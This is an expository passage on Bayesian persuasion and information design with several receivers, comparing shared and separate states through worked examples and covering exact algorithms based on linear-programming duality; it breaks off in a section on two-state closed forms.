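# Information design with a shared state and with a joint outcome: what makes persuading several receivers tractable, and what fails when the states are exponentially many

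## The model, and three meanings of independence

Information design is a branch of game theory, also studied by computer scientists, about how a sender should reveal what it knows to receivers who then act in their own interest. The sender can influence the receivers only through what they learn, and cannot pay them, give them orders or change the rules. Court evidence, clinical trials, product demonstrations, hospital ratings and school grades all have something of this structure. With a single receiver, the problem is usually called Bayesian persuasion.

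### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. A judge wants the correct verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both start with the same estimate of the probability of guilt. *Bayesian Persuasion* sets it at 0.3, and Dughmi and Xu's *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2016) sets it at 1/3, which gives rounder numbers. The prosecutor decides in advance what to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must then report the full outcome to the judge.

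An investigation that turns up nothing either way leaves the odds at one in three, and the judge always acquits. An investigation that uncovers the whole truth leads to conviction one time in three. The prosecutor can do better than both with a test that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for half of the innocent ones. Out of 300 defendants, 100 are guilty and 200 innocent. The "guilty" report falls on all 100 of the guilty and on 100 of the innocent, so a judge who sees it faces even odds and convicts. That makes 200 convictions in 300 cases, or 2/3. (If the judge acquits at exactly even odds, the prosecutor has to include slightly fewer than half of the innocent, and gets just under 2/3.)

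No investigation can produce convictions more than 2/3 of the time. Because the judge reasons correctly, the judge's belief in guilt after the report, averaged over all possible reports, must equal the prior of 1/3. The judge convicts only at beliefs of 1/2 or more, so convicting more than 2/3 of the time would push that average above 1/3. The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, which leads to 200 correct verdicts out of 300, the same number as acquitting everyone. All of this holds even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

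### The terms, and the linear program

In this example, the state of nature θ is whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Payoffs depend on θ, but the receiver cannot see it. The sender and receiver share a prior μ, which gives the probability of each state before any signal. A signalling scheme is a rule that assigns signals to states, and it may be random, as it is for the innocent defendants above. A signal is a label whose meaning comes from how often the scheme sends it in each state, so a prosecutor who reported "guilty" in every case would convey nothing.

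The sender announces the scheme first and must keep to it. Nature then draws the state, the scheme produces a signal, and the receiver updates by Bayes' rule and acts. Without this commitment, a setting game theorists call cheap talk, a prosecutor facing an innocent defendant would always send the "guilty" report, the judge would expect this, and the prosecutor would lose the gain from persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases in which law or procedure supplies the commitment, such as the duty of American prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, or the registration of drug trials before they begin. Dughmi adds, in the 2017 survey *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, that a sender who runs an automated scheme could publish its source code and let receivers audit it over time. These arguments cover only some settings. Where they fail, the model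 still gives an upper bound on the sender's gain, because Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication between the same parties gives the sender a larger one. The sender need not learn the state. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, give the example of a doctor who chooses how accurate a diagnostic test will be without knowing the patient's condition.

Signals can always take the form of recommended actions. If a scheme uses five signals and three of them lead the judge to convict, those three can be merged into one message, "convict". Conviction was the best response to the belief each of them produced, so it is also the best response to the average of those beliefs, and the judge behaves as before. A receiver with k actions therefore needs at most k messages. On hearing a recommendation, the receiver must do at least as well by following it as by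 taking any other action. This is the obedience condition, also called persuasiveness or incentive compatibility, and a scheme that meets it is persuasive.

Finding the best scheme is now a linear program, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints, and fast general algorithms exist for this. When the receiver takes action a in state θ, the sender's payoff is s(θ,a) and the receiver's is r(θ,a). The scheme recommends a in that state with probability φ(a|θ). These probabilities are the variables of the program, one for each pair of state and action.

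```
maximise    Σθ Σa μ(θ) φ(a|θ) s(θ,a)

subject to  Σθ μ(θ) φ(a|θ) [r(θ,a) − r(θ,b)] ≥ 0   for all actions a, b
            Σa φ(a|θ) = 1                           for every state θ
            φ(a|θ) ≥ 0                              for every θ and a
```

The first line of constraints imposes obedience. For the prosecutor, let x be the probability of recommending conviction when the defendant is guilty and y the probability when the defendant is innocent. The objective is x/3 + 2y/3. Obedience to "convict" requires x/3 − 2y/3 ≥ 0, so y can be at most half of x. The best choice is x = 1 and y = 1/2, with value 2/3. The obedience condition for "acquit" then holds strictly.

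This set-up assumes that the sender knows the prior and that the receiver has no information of their own. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, drops the first assumption by pairing a judge who knows the odds of guilt with an inexperienced prosecutor who does not. With two states and many actions, Rosenthal finds a saddle point, meaning a scheme and a worst-case prior that are each the best reply to the other. With two actions and many states, there is none. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, drop the second assumption. They consider a regulator who wants to stop a depositor from running on a bank that is solvent or insolvent with equal probability. Staying pays the depositor 0.9 if the bank is solvent and −1 if it is not, and running pays 0. If the depositor has no private information, the regulator can reduce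 the chance of a run on an insolvent bank to 10 per cent. If the depositor already has a private tip that is right 70 per cent of the time, their formula gives 43 per cent, even when the regulator knows what the tip was.

### Several receivers

The general theory of many receivers grew out of two older problems. Game theorists had studied mediators who help players coordinate but know nothing that the players do not, and Kamenica and Gentzkow had studied an informed sender with one receiver. Bergemann and Morris (2016) combine the two in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*. They split a game into a basic game (actions, payoffs, prior) and an information structure (who sees which signal), and describe every outcome that additional information could produce.

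Most of the algorithmic work uses a narrower model from *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019). A sender sends a private signal to each of n receivers, and each receiver either adopts a product (action 1) or does not (action 0). There are no externalities, meaning that each receiver's payoff depends only on the state and that receiver's own action. The sender's payoff may depend in any way on which set of receivers adopts. *Private Bayesian persuasion* began with two states, and *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2017) extended the model to many.

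Let u_i(θ) be what receiver i gains in state θ from adopting rather than not adopting, and x_i(θ) the probability that the scheme recommends adoption to i in that state. Obedience for receiver i becomes

```
Σθ μ(θ) x_i(θ) u_i(θ) ≥ 0
```

which is the judge's condition again, once per receiver. (When the sender always prefers more adopters, the matching condition for action 0 takes care of itself.) The inequality contains only the receiver's own probabilities. How the scheme correlates one receiver's recommendation with another's does not enter into it, so the sender can set the correlation freely.

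An example that Dughmi adapts from Arieli and Babichenko shows how much this freedom can help. An academic adviser recommends a student to two fellowship programmes. The student is excellent with probability 1/3 and weak with probability 2/3. A programme gains 1 from funding an excellent student and loses 1 from funding a weak one. The adviser gets 1 if at least one programme makes an award. With one public letter, the adviser's best option is the prosecutor's scheme, which secures an award with probability 2/3. With private letters, the adviser recommends an excellent student to both programmes and a weak student to exactly one, chosen by a coin toss. Each programme still sees a favourable letter for every excellent student and half of the weak ones, so it follows the recommendation, and every student gets at least one award.

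Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2024), in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, prove that the same freedom exists for any finite set of states and any number of actions. Conditional on the state, any joint distribution of the receivers' beliefs is achievable if each receiver's own distribution of beliefs would be achievable with that receiver alone. This holds because each receiver sees only their own signal, and changing its correlation with other receivers' signals within a state does not change its relation to the state. Joint beliefs are much more constrained when the state is not fixed, because two receivers with the same prior can never be certain of different states at once, and milder versions of that limit also restrict partial disagreement.

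Public signals remove that freedom because all receivers see the same message and share the same belief, so each message must persuade every receiver whom it asks to act. Externalities create a different difficulty, because a receiver who cares what the others do also cares what they have heard. Obedience then no longer depends on that receiver's own probabilities alone, and the sender has to coordinate the receivers' behaviour as well as inform them. *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2024) studies this setting for receivers who fall into a few types. Kamenica and Gentzkow noted in 2011 that their method extends easily to public signals, and to private signals when no receiver cares what the others do and the sender's payoff is a sum over receivers, but not to private signals with externalities.

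### What "independent" refers to

The word "independent" turns up throughout this literature, and it describes three unrelated properties.

In one sense, receivers are independent when their payoffs have no externalities. This is a property of the game, fixed before anyone designs a scheme.

Independence can describe the signals. An independent signalling scheme, in the sense of Dughmi and Xu's paper on many receivers, looks at the state and then randomises separately for each receiver. The sender chooses this property and usually does worse with it. If the fellowship adviser tossed a separate coin for each programme when the student is weak, both of a weak student's letters would be unfavourable a quarter of the time, and the adviser's success rate would fall from 1 to 5/6. Such signals are independent given the state but correlated overall, because an excellent student gets two favourable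 letters. Each programme receives a favourable letter with probability 2/3, and both do with probability 1/2, where full independence would give 4/9.

Independence can also describe the prior. When the state has several parts, such as the returns of several stocks, the prior is a product prior if those parts are independent of each other before anyone sends a signal. The sender takes the prior as given.

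None of these properties implies another. The fellowship example has no externalities, but its best scheme uses strongly dependent signals, and its state has only one part, so the product-prior condition does not arise. Some authors also use "independent" for own-part signalling, in which each signal depends on only one part of the state. If the randomisation is separate for each part, own-part signalling produces fully independent signals under a product prior, but the signals may be correlated under other priors.

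The main results of Dughmi and Xu on one receiver and of Dughmi and Xu on many receivers lean on different properties:

| Result | No externalities | Signals independent given the state | Product prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best private scheme, many receivers, listed states | needed | no, signals may correlate | not needed |
| Guaranteed share of the best value from separate signals, submodular objective (each further adopter adds less) | needed | yes, the sender accepts this limit | not needed |
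| Hardness of near-best public signals, many receivers | holds, and the problem is still hard | one message only | not used |
| Exact best scheme, one receiver, identically distributed actions | one receiver only | one signal only | needed, with identical parts |
| Hardness of the exact best value, one receiver, differing actions | one receiver only | one signal only | holds, and the problem is still hard |
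| Near-best scheme from random draws of the state | needed when there are many receivers | not needed | not needed |

An algorithm for "independent" receivers may therefore be useless for "independent" states, and the reverse.

### 3.5 billion states, 60 numbers

A common state is one fact that matters to every receiver and usually has a few possible values, such as guilty or innocent. A joint outcome is a vector with a separate part for each receiver, action or source of information. With 20 parts and three possible values for each, there are 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 states. Under a product prior, 60 probabilities describe the whole distribution, three for each part.

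For a single receiver who chooses among 20 actions, the linear program above needs 60 variables if the state is common and has three values. If the state is the joint outcome, it needs about 70 billion, which would take more than 500 gigabytes to store at eight bytes each. The program still describes the best scheme correctly, but whether it is efficient depends on how the input is given. An algorithm is efficient when its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. If the input is a full list of states and probabilities, the program is efficient, because the input is already as long as the list. If the input is 60 numbers, the same program is exponentially longer than the input. A correlated prior over 20 parts has no short description in general, and a sender may only be able to draw samples from it.

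More receivers make the program larger even when the state is common. The multi-receiver program has a variable for each split of the receivers into adopters and non-adopters in each state, and 20 receivers with two actions can split in about a million ways. That gives about three million variables with a three-valued common state and 3.7 quadrillion with the joint outcome.

A large count does not prove that a problem is hard. Suppose that each of 20 receivers cares only about their own part of the state, and that the sender's payoff is a sum of terms, each involving one receiver's action and part. The problem then splits into 20 small programs with six variables each, no matter how the prior correlates the parts. The problem can be hard only if something ties the parts together, such as a receiver who must choose one action out of 20 or a sender who cares about the combination of adopters.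 Even then, hardness has to be proved.

### A table or a procedure

Computing a scheme can mean listing all its non-zero probabilities in a table, or giving an algorithm that takes the state at hand and returns a signal with the right probabilities. In their paper on many receivers, Dughmi and Xu use the first meaning when the prior comes as a list and the second when it comes through samples. When a joint outcome has billions of possible states, the table is too large to compute, but the sender needs a signal only for the one state that occurs.

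Some good procedures are very short. In an example that Dughmi adapts from the one-receiver paper, an adviser has many graduating students and a company will hire one of them. Each student is equally likely to be weak, a short-term achiever or a long-term achiever, independently of the rest, and is worth 0, slightly more than 1, or 2 to the company. The adviser wants the company to hire a short-term achiever. With 20 students there are again 3.5 billion states, but the best scheme is to recommend a short-term achiever at random if there is one, and otherwise to recommend any student at random. The adviser gets the desired hire in about 99.97 per cent of cases, against one third if the company learns nothing and about 0.03 per cent if it learns everything. The company follows the recommendation because the recommended student is worth about 1 + ε on average and each of the others about 1 +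 0.3ε, where 1 + ε is the value of a short-term achiever.

Whether a receiver obeys a recommendation depends on the whole rule, including what it recommends in other states. Recommending "convict" with probability 1/2 when the defendant is innocent is persuasive only because the same rule always recommends "convict" when the defendant is guilty. An algorithm that handles one state at a time therefore has to behave as if it had already fixed its recommendations in billions of others.

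For one receiver and a product prior whose components have different distributions, Dughmi and Xu prove that the sender's best expected payoff is hard to compute exactly. This does not rule out an efficient procedure that draws signals from the best scheme, state by state, without computing that payoff. In some auction problems, the best revenue is hard to calculate but the auction that earns it is easy to run. Dughmi's survey lists the corresponding question for persuasion as open.

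## A worked comparison: one shared state against separate states

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a machine to n factories. A factory that buys gains 1 if the machine is good for it and loses 1 if the machine is bad for it, so it buys whenever good is at least as likely as bad. Before any signal, each factory believes the machine is good for it with probability 1/3. In one version, the machine is good if it is reliable, which is the same for every factory, so there is one shared state with two values. In the other version, the machine is good for a factory if it fits that factory's production line, and the fits are independent, so the state is a joint outcome with n parts and 2^n possible values.

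The two versions are identical for a single factory, because its prior and payoffs are the same in both and the other factories' actions don't affect it. Any difference in what the manufacturer can achieve must come from how the factories' individual problems combine. The values below are calculated directly from the model, using only the obedience condition and arithmetic.

### The budget

Obedience requires that a factory hear "buy" at least as often when the machine is good for it as when it is bad. With private signals, the manufacturer can always say "buy" to a factory whose part is good, because this loosens that factory's obedience condition, no other factory sees the message, and an extra sale never hurts the manufacturer. Since the part is good with probability 1/3, the manufacturer may also say "buy" when it is bad, up to a total probability of 1/3. The part is bad with probability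 2/3, so the manufacturer can do this in half of the bad cases.

Each factory therefore buys at most 2/3 of the time in either version. With private signals this is the only limit, because the sender can correlate messages freely within each state, as Arieli and colleagues showed. The manufacturer only has to choose the states in which each factory buys, within this limit.

### Selling to every factory

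Suppose first that the manufacturer gains only if all n factories buy, perhaps because production is not worth starting for fewer.

With a shared state, sending every factory the same message under the prosecutor's scheme from the courtroom example makes them all buy with probability 2/3. No scheme can do better, because the probability that all of them buy is at most the probability that any given one buys, which is at most 2/3. The maximum is the same for every n, whether the messages are private or public.

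With separate states, it matters how many parts are bad. The factories are identical, so shuffling their names at random in any scheme leaves its value and its obedience conditions intact. The manufacturer can therefore treat all states with the same number of bad parts alike, a use of symmetry that also works in larger problems. Let P(k) be the probability of exactly k bad parts and q_k the probability that all the factories hear "buy" in such a state. In the remaining cases, the manufacturer says "buy" only to factories whose parts are good. A sale to everyone with k bad parts draws on k factories' budgets, and the budgets add up to n/3, so the problem becomes

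```
maximise    Σk P(k) q_k
subject to  Σk k P(k) q_k ≤ n/3
            0 ≤ q_k ≤ 1                 for k = 0, 1, ..., n

where       P(k) = C(n,k) 2^k / 3^n
```

This has n + 1 variables instead of 2^n. The solution fills the states that use the least budget first, starting from k = 0 and increasing k until the budget runs out.

With two factories, the probabilities of zero, one and two bad parts are 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, and the budget is 2/3, or 6/9. Selling to both when neither part is bad uses none of the budget. Selling to both when one part is bad uses 4/9, which leaves 2/9. When both parts are bad, each unit of probability uses 2 units of budget, so the remaining 2/9 covers 1/9 of probability. The total probability of selling to both is 1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 2/3, the same as with a shared state.

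With three factories, the probabilities of zero to three bad parts are 1/27, 6/27, 12/27 and 8/27, and the budget is 27/27. Selling to everyone in the states with one bad part uses 6/27 of the budget, which leaves 21/27. Doing the same in all the states with two bad parts would use 24/27, so the manufacturer can sell to everyone in only 7/8 of those cases, which have probability 10.5/27. The total probability of selling to everyone is 1/27 + 6/27 + 10.5/27 = 17.5/27, or 35/54, which is slightly below 2/3.

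The loss starts at three factories. To reach 2/3, every factory must use its whole budget, and all the factories must buy together or not at all. A factory with a good part always buys, so all of them would have to buy in every state with at least one good part. Those states have probability 5/9 with two factories, which is below 2/3, but 19/27 with three, which exceeds 2/3 by 1/27.

As n grows, the private value falls towards 1/2. About two thirds of the parts are then almost always bad, so if everyone buys with probability p, each factory buys a bad part with probability at least about 2p/3. A factory can be persuaded to buy a bad part with probability at most 1/3, the prior probability that its part is good, so p can be at most about 1/2. The limit depends on the prior. If good had probability 0.3, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's original example, the shared-state value would be 0.6 and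 the limit with separate states would be 3/7, or about 0.43.

### One message for everyone

A public signal is more restrictive, because the budget argument relies on the manufacturer being able to say "buy" to one factory without the others hearing it. When the message is "everyone buy", each factory must find good at least as likely as bad given that message alone. Good parts in states where the sale to everyone fails no longer help. The constraint becomes

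```
Σk (n − 2k) P(k) q_k ≥ 0
```

so that, on average, at most half of the parts are bad when everyone buys.

With two factories, the states with no bad parts contribute 2/9 and those with one contribute nothing, which leaves room for states with two bad parts up to a total probability of 1/9. The value is again 2/3. With three factories, the states with zero and one bad part contribute 3/27 and 6/27. Each state with two bad parts uses up 1 per unit of probability, so these states can be included up to a total probability of 9/27, and the value is 1/27 + 6/27 + 9/27 = 16/27.

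The private scheme does better with three factories because it includes some single sales that earn the manufacturer nothing but make "buy" a more reliable message. When exactly two parts are bad, one eighth of the time it sends "buy" only to the factory whose part is good. Without these single sales, each factory would be told to buy a good part with probability 8.5/27 and a bad part with probability 9/27, so it would not obey.

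The advantage of private messages disappears if the buyers must decide together. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, study voters, each with their own good or bad state, who must all approve a project for it to go ahead. A vote matters only when everyone else approves, so a voter told to approve reasons as if all the others had been told the same. If each voter loses 1 from a bad project, their obedience condition is the public one above, and private messages also give 2/3 for two voters and 16/27 for three. Bardhi and Guo prove more generally that, under unanimity, it makes no difference whether the voters see each other's recommendations. The value of 35/54 depends on each factory buying, and bearing the consequences, on its own.

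With a public signal, the value falls to 0 as n grows. For large n, close to two thirds of the parts are bad in almost every state. The states needed to balance these, where at most half the parts are bad, have vanishing probability.

### Each part on its own

Now suppose that a different laboratory tests the machine for each factory and sees none of the others' results. Each message then depends on only one part. If the laboratories also randomise separately, the factories' decisions are independent. Each factory buys with probability at most 2/3, so all n buy with probability at most (2/3)^n, which is 4/9 for two factories and 8/27 for three. Bardhi and Guo find the same separation in their voting model when the states are independent, with the best scheme treating each voter as if there were no others.

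Some of this loss arises because the laboratories randomise separately. Suppose the laboratories share one coin toss that the factories do not see. On heads, every laboratory says "buy" whatever it finds, and on tails, it says "buy" only if its part is good. Each factory still hears "buy" in half of its bad cases, so it obeys. Everyone buys on heads, and on tails if every part is good, so the probability that everyone buys is 1/2 + (1/2)(1/3)^n. This is the best that laboratories with shared randomness can do, and for large n it matches the best private scheme.

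The table gives the probability that every factory buys.

| Factories | Shared state, private or public | Separate states, private | Separate states, public | One part per message, shared coin | One part per message, separate coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.648 | 0.593 | 0.519 | 0.296 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.584 | 0.313 | 0.500 | 0.017 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

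With ten factories, laboratories that each see one part and share a coin flip do better than a manufacturer who sees everything but has to speak publicly.

A related loss appears when a single receiver cares about all the parts. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) considers a receiver whose payoff from acting is the sum of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −2. A sender who sees both numbers can get the receiver to act with probability 3/4 by sending the same message in every state except the one where both are −2. If a separate source reports on each number, and each gives a favourable report in as many of the −2 cases as it can, the receiver acts only when both reports are favourable, which has probability 9/16. The sender can raise this to 3/5 by having one source reveal nothing and the other give a favourable report in fewer of the −2 cases. So the best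 scheme in which each source reports only on its own part can treat two identical parts differently. The paper also bounds the loss for any number of parts.

### Selling to at least one factory

The comparison changes if the manufacturer needs only one buyer, for example as a reference customer. Take two factories again.

With a shared state, this is the fellowship problem from the previous section, where private messages guarantee a sale and a public message produces one with probability only 2/3.

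With separate states, a public message also guarantees a sale. The manufacturer publicly names one factory that should buy. If exactly one part is good, it names the factory with the good part, and otherwise it tosses a coin. The named factory's part is good whenever at least one part is good, which has probability 5/9, so that factory buys. The other factory's part is good with probability only 1/9, so it does not buy. Private messages can do everything a public message can, so they guarantee a sale too.

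If separate laboratories use separate coins, each factory fails to buy with probability 1/3, so at least one buys with probability 1 − 1/9 = 8/9. A shared coin raises this probability to 1. On heads, factory 1 hears "buy" whatever the quality of its part, and factory 2 hears it only if its part is good. On tails, the roles are reversed. This scheme uses up each factory's budget exactly.

Separate states can therefore raise or lower the sender's payoff, depending on the objective. With a public signal and two factories, they raise the chance of at least one sale from 2/3 to 1. With three factories, they lower the chance of selling to all of them. The gain can be much larger than in this example. Dughmi and Xu give a shared-state problem with n identical receivers in which the state is good with probability 1/(n+1) and the sender needs one receiver to act. Private signals achieve this every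 time, but a public signal achieves it only with probability 2/(n+1), which is 1/5 for nine receivers. If the nine receivers had independent states, at least one state would be good with probability 1 − 0.9^9, or about 0.61. The sender could then get a receiver to act every time by publicly naming one whose state is good, or any receiver if there is none.

Separate states help here because one public message can raise one factory's belief and lower another's, which is impossible when both care about the same fact. They hurt when every factory has to act, because good news about one part has to make up for bad news about others in the same state. In both cases, the difficulty is coordinating the recommendations across parts.

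### Counting sales

If the manufacturer wants as many sales as possible, it has no reason to coordinate the factories' purchases. The expected number of buyers is the sum of each factory's probability of buying, and correlation between factories does not affect it.

The full program for this objective has a variable for every state and every set of buyers. With 20 factories and separate states, that is 2^20 × 2^20, or about 1.1 trillion. Take any scheme and, for one factory, average its probability of hearing "buy" over all the other factories' parts. Two numbers remain, g for when its own part is good and b for when it is bad. The factory's payoff depends only on its own part, so its obedience condition depends only on g and b, and so does its contribution to the objective. Each factory therefore has its own small program:

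```
maximise    g/3 + 2b/3
subject to  g/3 − 2b/3 ≥ 0
            0 ≤ g, b ≤ 1
```

The solution is g = 1 and b = 1/2, with value 2/3 per factory and 2n/3 in total. Averaging reduces the 1.1 trillion variables to 40 without lowering the optimal value, because applying g and b to each factory separately is also a valid private scheme. With a correlated prior, each factory's program still depends only on the probability that its own part is good.

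A laboratory that sees only one part can run this scheme, so the manufacturer loses nothing here by using own-part signalling. With independent parts, the manufacturer could even publish all the recommendations, since one factory's recommendation carries no information about another's part. With correlated parts, publishing them could reveal too much to each factory about its own part. The splitting argument fails for public signals in general, and Dughmi and Xu prove that with one public message even this objective can be hard to approximate.

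### When the factories differ

The calculations for identical factories were short because only the number of bad parts mattered. In an example with three voters from Bardhi and Guo, it also matters whose state is bad. Each voter's state is good with probability 0.9, independently. The strictest voter needs odds of 20 to 1 that their own state is good before approving, the next needs 15 to 1, and the most lenient needs about 10 to 1. If only the most lenient voter's state is bad, the best scheme always gets the project approved. The probability of approval is about 70 per cent if only the middle voter's state is bad, and 54 per cent if only the strictest voter's is. Although the states are independent, whether the scheme recommends approval to one voter depends on the others' states. The best joint scheme wins approval with probability 0.910, compared with 0.898 if each voter's message depends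 only on that voter's own state.

A few cases worked by hand can refute a general claim, such as that separate states always hurt the sender, but they reveal little about how the computation grows with the number of receivers. If each voter has a separate binary state, three different voters give eight joint states and thirty give more than a billion. Whether the sender's problem can be solved without listing all of them depends on the sender's objective and on how the receivers differ.

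## Exact algorithms when the state is shared and its values can be listed

Even when all the receivers care about one shared state with a few possible values, the number of sets of receivers doubles with each new receiver. With three states and 100 receivers, a private scheme assigns probabilities to 3 × 2^100 combinations of a state and a set of adopters. Dughmi and Xu, in their paper on many receivers, prove exactly which objectives let the sender find the best scheme without going through all these combinations.

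### The program

Let f_θ(S) be the sender's payoff in state θ when exactly the receivers in the set S adopt, and suppose that an extra adopter never lowers it. Let φ(S|θ) be the probability that the scheme recommends adoption to exactly the receivers in S. The best private scheme solves

```
maximise    Σθ μ(θ) ΣS φ(S|θ) fθ(S)

subject to  Σθ μ(θ) xi(θ) ui(θ) ≥ 0      for every receiver i
            ΣS φ(S|θ) = 1                for every state θ
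            φ(S|θ) ≥ 0                   for every θ and S

where       xi(θ) = the sum of φ(S|θ) over all sets S that contain i
```

There are 2^n variables for each state but, apart from the sign conditions, only one constraint for each receiver and one for each state.

Suppose the manufacturer offers the machine, whose reliability is the shared state, to three factories. The prior probability that the machine is good is 1/3. Each factory gains 1 from buying a good machine, while a bad one costs factory A 1/2, factory B 2 and factory C 5. The manufacturer earns 1 if at least two factories buy, and nothing otherwise.

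If the machine is good, the manufacturer tells all three factories to buy. If it is bad, obedience allows the manufacturer to say "buy" to A always, to B in at most a quarter of cases, and to C in at most a tenth. Any sale to two factories includes B or C, so it can happen in at most 35 per cent of the bad cases. The manufacturer reaches this limit by telling only A and B to buy in a quarter of the bad cases and only A and C in another tenth. It succeeds with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(0.35) = 17/30, or about 0.567. With a single public message, the probability would be 1/2, because two factories would buy only if B were willing to.

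### One price per receiver

Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solutions bound the value of the original. To find this one, attach a price α_i ≥ 0 to each receiver and imagine that the sender collects an extra α_i u_i(θ) whenever it recommends adoption to receiver i in state θ. The extra is positive in states where adopting is good for the receiver and negative elsewhere. Under a persuasive scheme its average is at least zero, because that is what obedience requires, so it never makes the scheme look worse than it is. Now drop the obedience conditions. Nothing links the states any more, and the sender simply picks the best set in each one. No persuasive scheme can therefore be worth more than

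```
B(α) = Σθ μ(θ) · max over S of [ fθ(S) + Σ(i in S) αi ui(θ) ]
```

For the three factories, let the prices be 0 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/5 for C. If the machine is good, the best set is all three, worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/5 = 1.7. If it is bad, selling to A and B is worth 1 − (1/2)(2) = 0, selling to A and C is worth 1 − (1/5)(5) = 0, and no other set is worth more. The bound is 1.7/3 = 17/30. The scheme above attains it and is therefore optimal. A's price is zero because A would buy without any information. B's price is the rate at which the manufacturer's probability of success would rise if B's obedience condition were loosened slightly.

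Linear programming duality guarantees that such a match always exists: the smallest B(α) equals the value of the best persuasive scheme. Written as a linear program, the dual has one price for each receiver and one value y_θ for each state:

```
minimise    Σθ yθ
subject to  yθ ≥ μ(θ) [ fθ(S) + Σ(i in S) αi ui(θ) ]     for every θ and S
            αi ≥ 0                                       for every i
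```

With 20 receivers and three states, the original program has about three million variables. Its dual has 23 variables but about three million constraints.

### From prices to an algorithm

Dughmi and Xu consider any class of objectives that never decrease when more receivers adopt. They prove that finding the best private scheme for an explicitly listed prior is tractable if and only if it is tractable to find the set S of receivers that maximises f(S) + Σ_{i∈S} w_i, for any f in the class and any weights w_i, positive or negative.

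Suppose first that there is an efficient procedure for the maximisation. The ellipsoid method solves linear programs that have few variables but too many constraints to write down. It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) known to contain a solution, and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid that the constraint rules out. Otherwise, it discards the half where the objective is worse. It then encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. The number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of variables and the length of the numbers involved, whatever the number of constraints. The method needs only a separation oracle, a procedure that finds a violated constraint whenever there is one.

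The maximisation procedure supplies the oracle. Each round tests trial values of α and y with one call for each state θ. The call finds the set S that maximises f_θ(S) + Σ_{i∈S} α_i u_i(θ). If μ(θ) times this maximum exceeds y_θ, the constraint for that state and set is violated. Otherwise, the constraints for θ hold for every set. If no state produces a violation, the trial point is feasible.

The ellipsoid method gives the sender the prices and the best value, but not a scheme. It encounters only polynomially many constraints of the dual during its run, and deleting the others would not change its answer. Each dual constraint corresponds to one variable φ(S|θ) of the original program. Keeping only the variables whose constraints were encountered leaves a small linear program with the same optimal value, and solving it gives the scheme. There is always a best scheme with at most one non-zero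 probability per constraint of the original program, or 23 in the example with 20 receivers.

The argument still holds if the sender sometimes wants fewer adopters, but the program then also needs the obedience conditions for "do not adopt". These conditions add a second dual variable for each receiver, which again enters as an additive weight.

For the converse, suppose private persuasion has an efficient algorithm, and take any f and weights w. Dughmi and Xu construct persuasion problems with two equally likely states. Every receiver gains 1 from adopting in the good state, and receiver i loses 1/a_i from adopting in the bad one, for some a_i between 0 and 1. The sender can recommend adoption to i in the bad state with probability at most a_i. Solving these problems for every choice of a amounts to optimising over the region of points (z, v) that satisfy Σ(i in S) z_i + v ≥ f(S) for every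 set S. By a classical theorem, an efficient algorithm for optimising over such a region yields one for testing whether a point lies in it. With z_i = −w_i, binary search for the smallest v that passes the test gives the maximum of f(S) + Σ(i in S) w_i, and a failed test just below that value identifies the maximising set.

The converse uses only two states, so any class of objectives that is efficiently solvable with two states is also efficiently solvable with a longer list of states.

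### Which objectives qualify

The maximisation is easy for anonymous objectives, which depend only on the number of adopters, like that of the manufacturer that needs at least two buyers. For each k from 0 to n, the best set of size k consists of the k receivers with the largest weights, so with 20 receivers there are 21 sets to compare instead of about a million.

Supermodular objectives, where an extra adopter adds at least as much when more receivers have already adopted, also qualify. Adding weights to a supermodular function leaves it supermodular, and efficient algorithms exist for maximising such functions. The objective is supermodular if the sender needs every receiver to adopt, or if the sender simply counts adopters. Submodular objectives, where an extra adopter adds at most as much when more receivers have already adopted, do not qualify in general, because maximising a submodular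 function plus weights is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems widely believed to have none.

The sender must also know the receivers' payoffs, since u_i(θ) appears in the weights. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender who persuades the same receivers repeatedly, while an adversary picks each receiver's payoffs every round from a fixed number of types. The sender learns the types only after the round. For supermodular and anonymous objectives, which are the easier ones when payoffs are known, the paper proves that no algorithm with polynomial running time per round can keep its average payoff close to any fixed fraction of what the best single scheme would have earned. For submodular objectives, such an algorithm can stay close to a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent. *Optimal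 Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) recovers efficient algorithms for supermodular and anonymous objectives by letting receivers report their types, with the sender offering a menu of schemes from which each type chooses.

### Closed forms for two states

The first results on this model covered a state with two values, and there the sender's problem shrinks further. In the good state the sender recommends adoption to everyone. In the bad state, Babichenko and Barman (2016), in *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, describe each receiver by one number, the persuasion level a_i. This is the largest probability with which the sender can recommend adoption to receiver i in the bad state:

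```
ai = min { [μ(good) · gain of i] / [μ(bad) · loss of i] , 1 }
```

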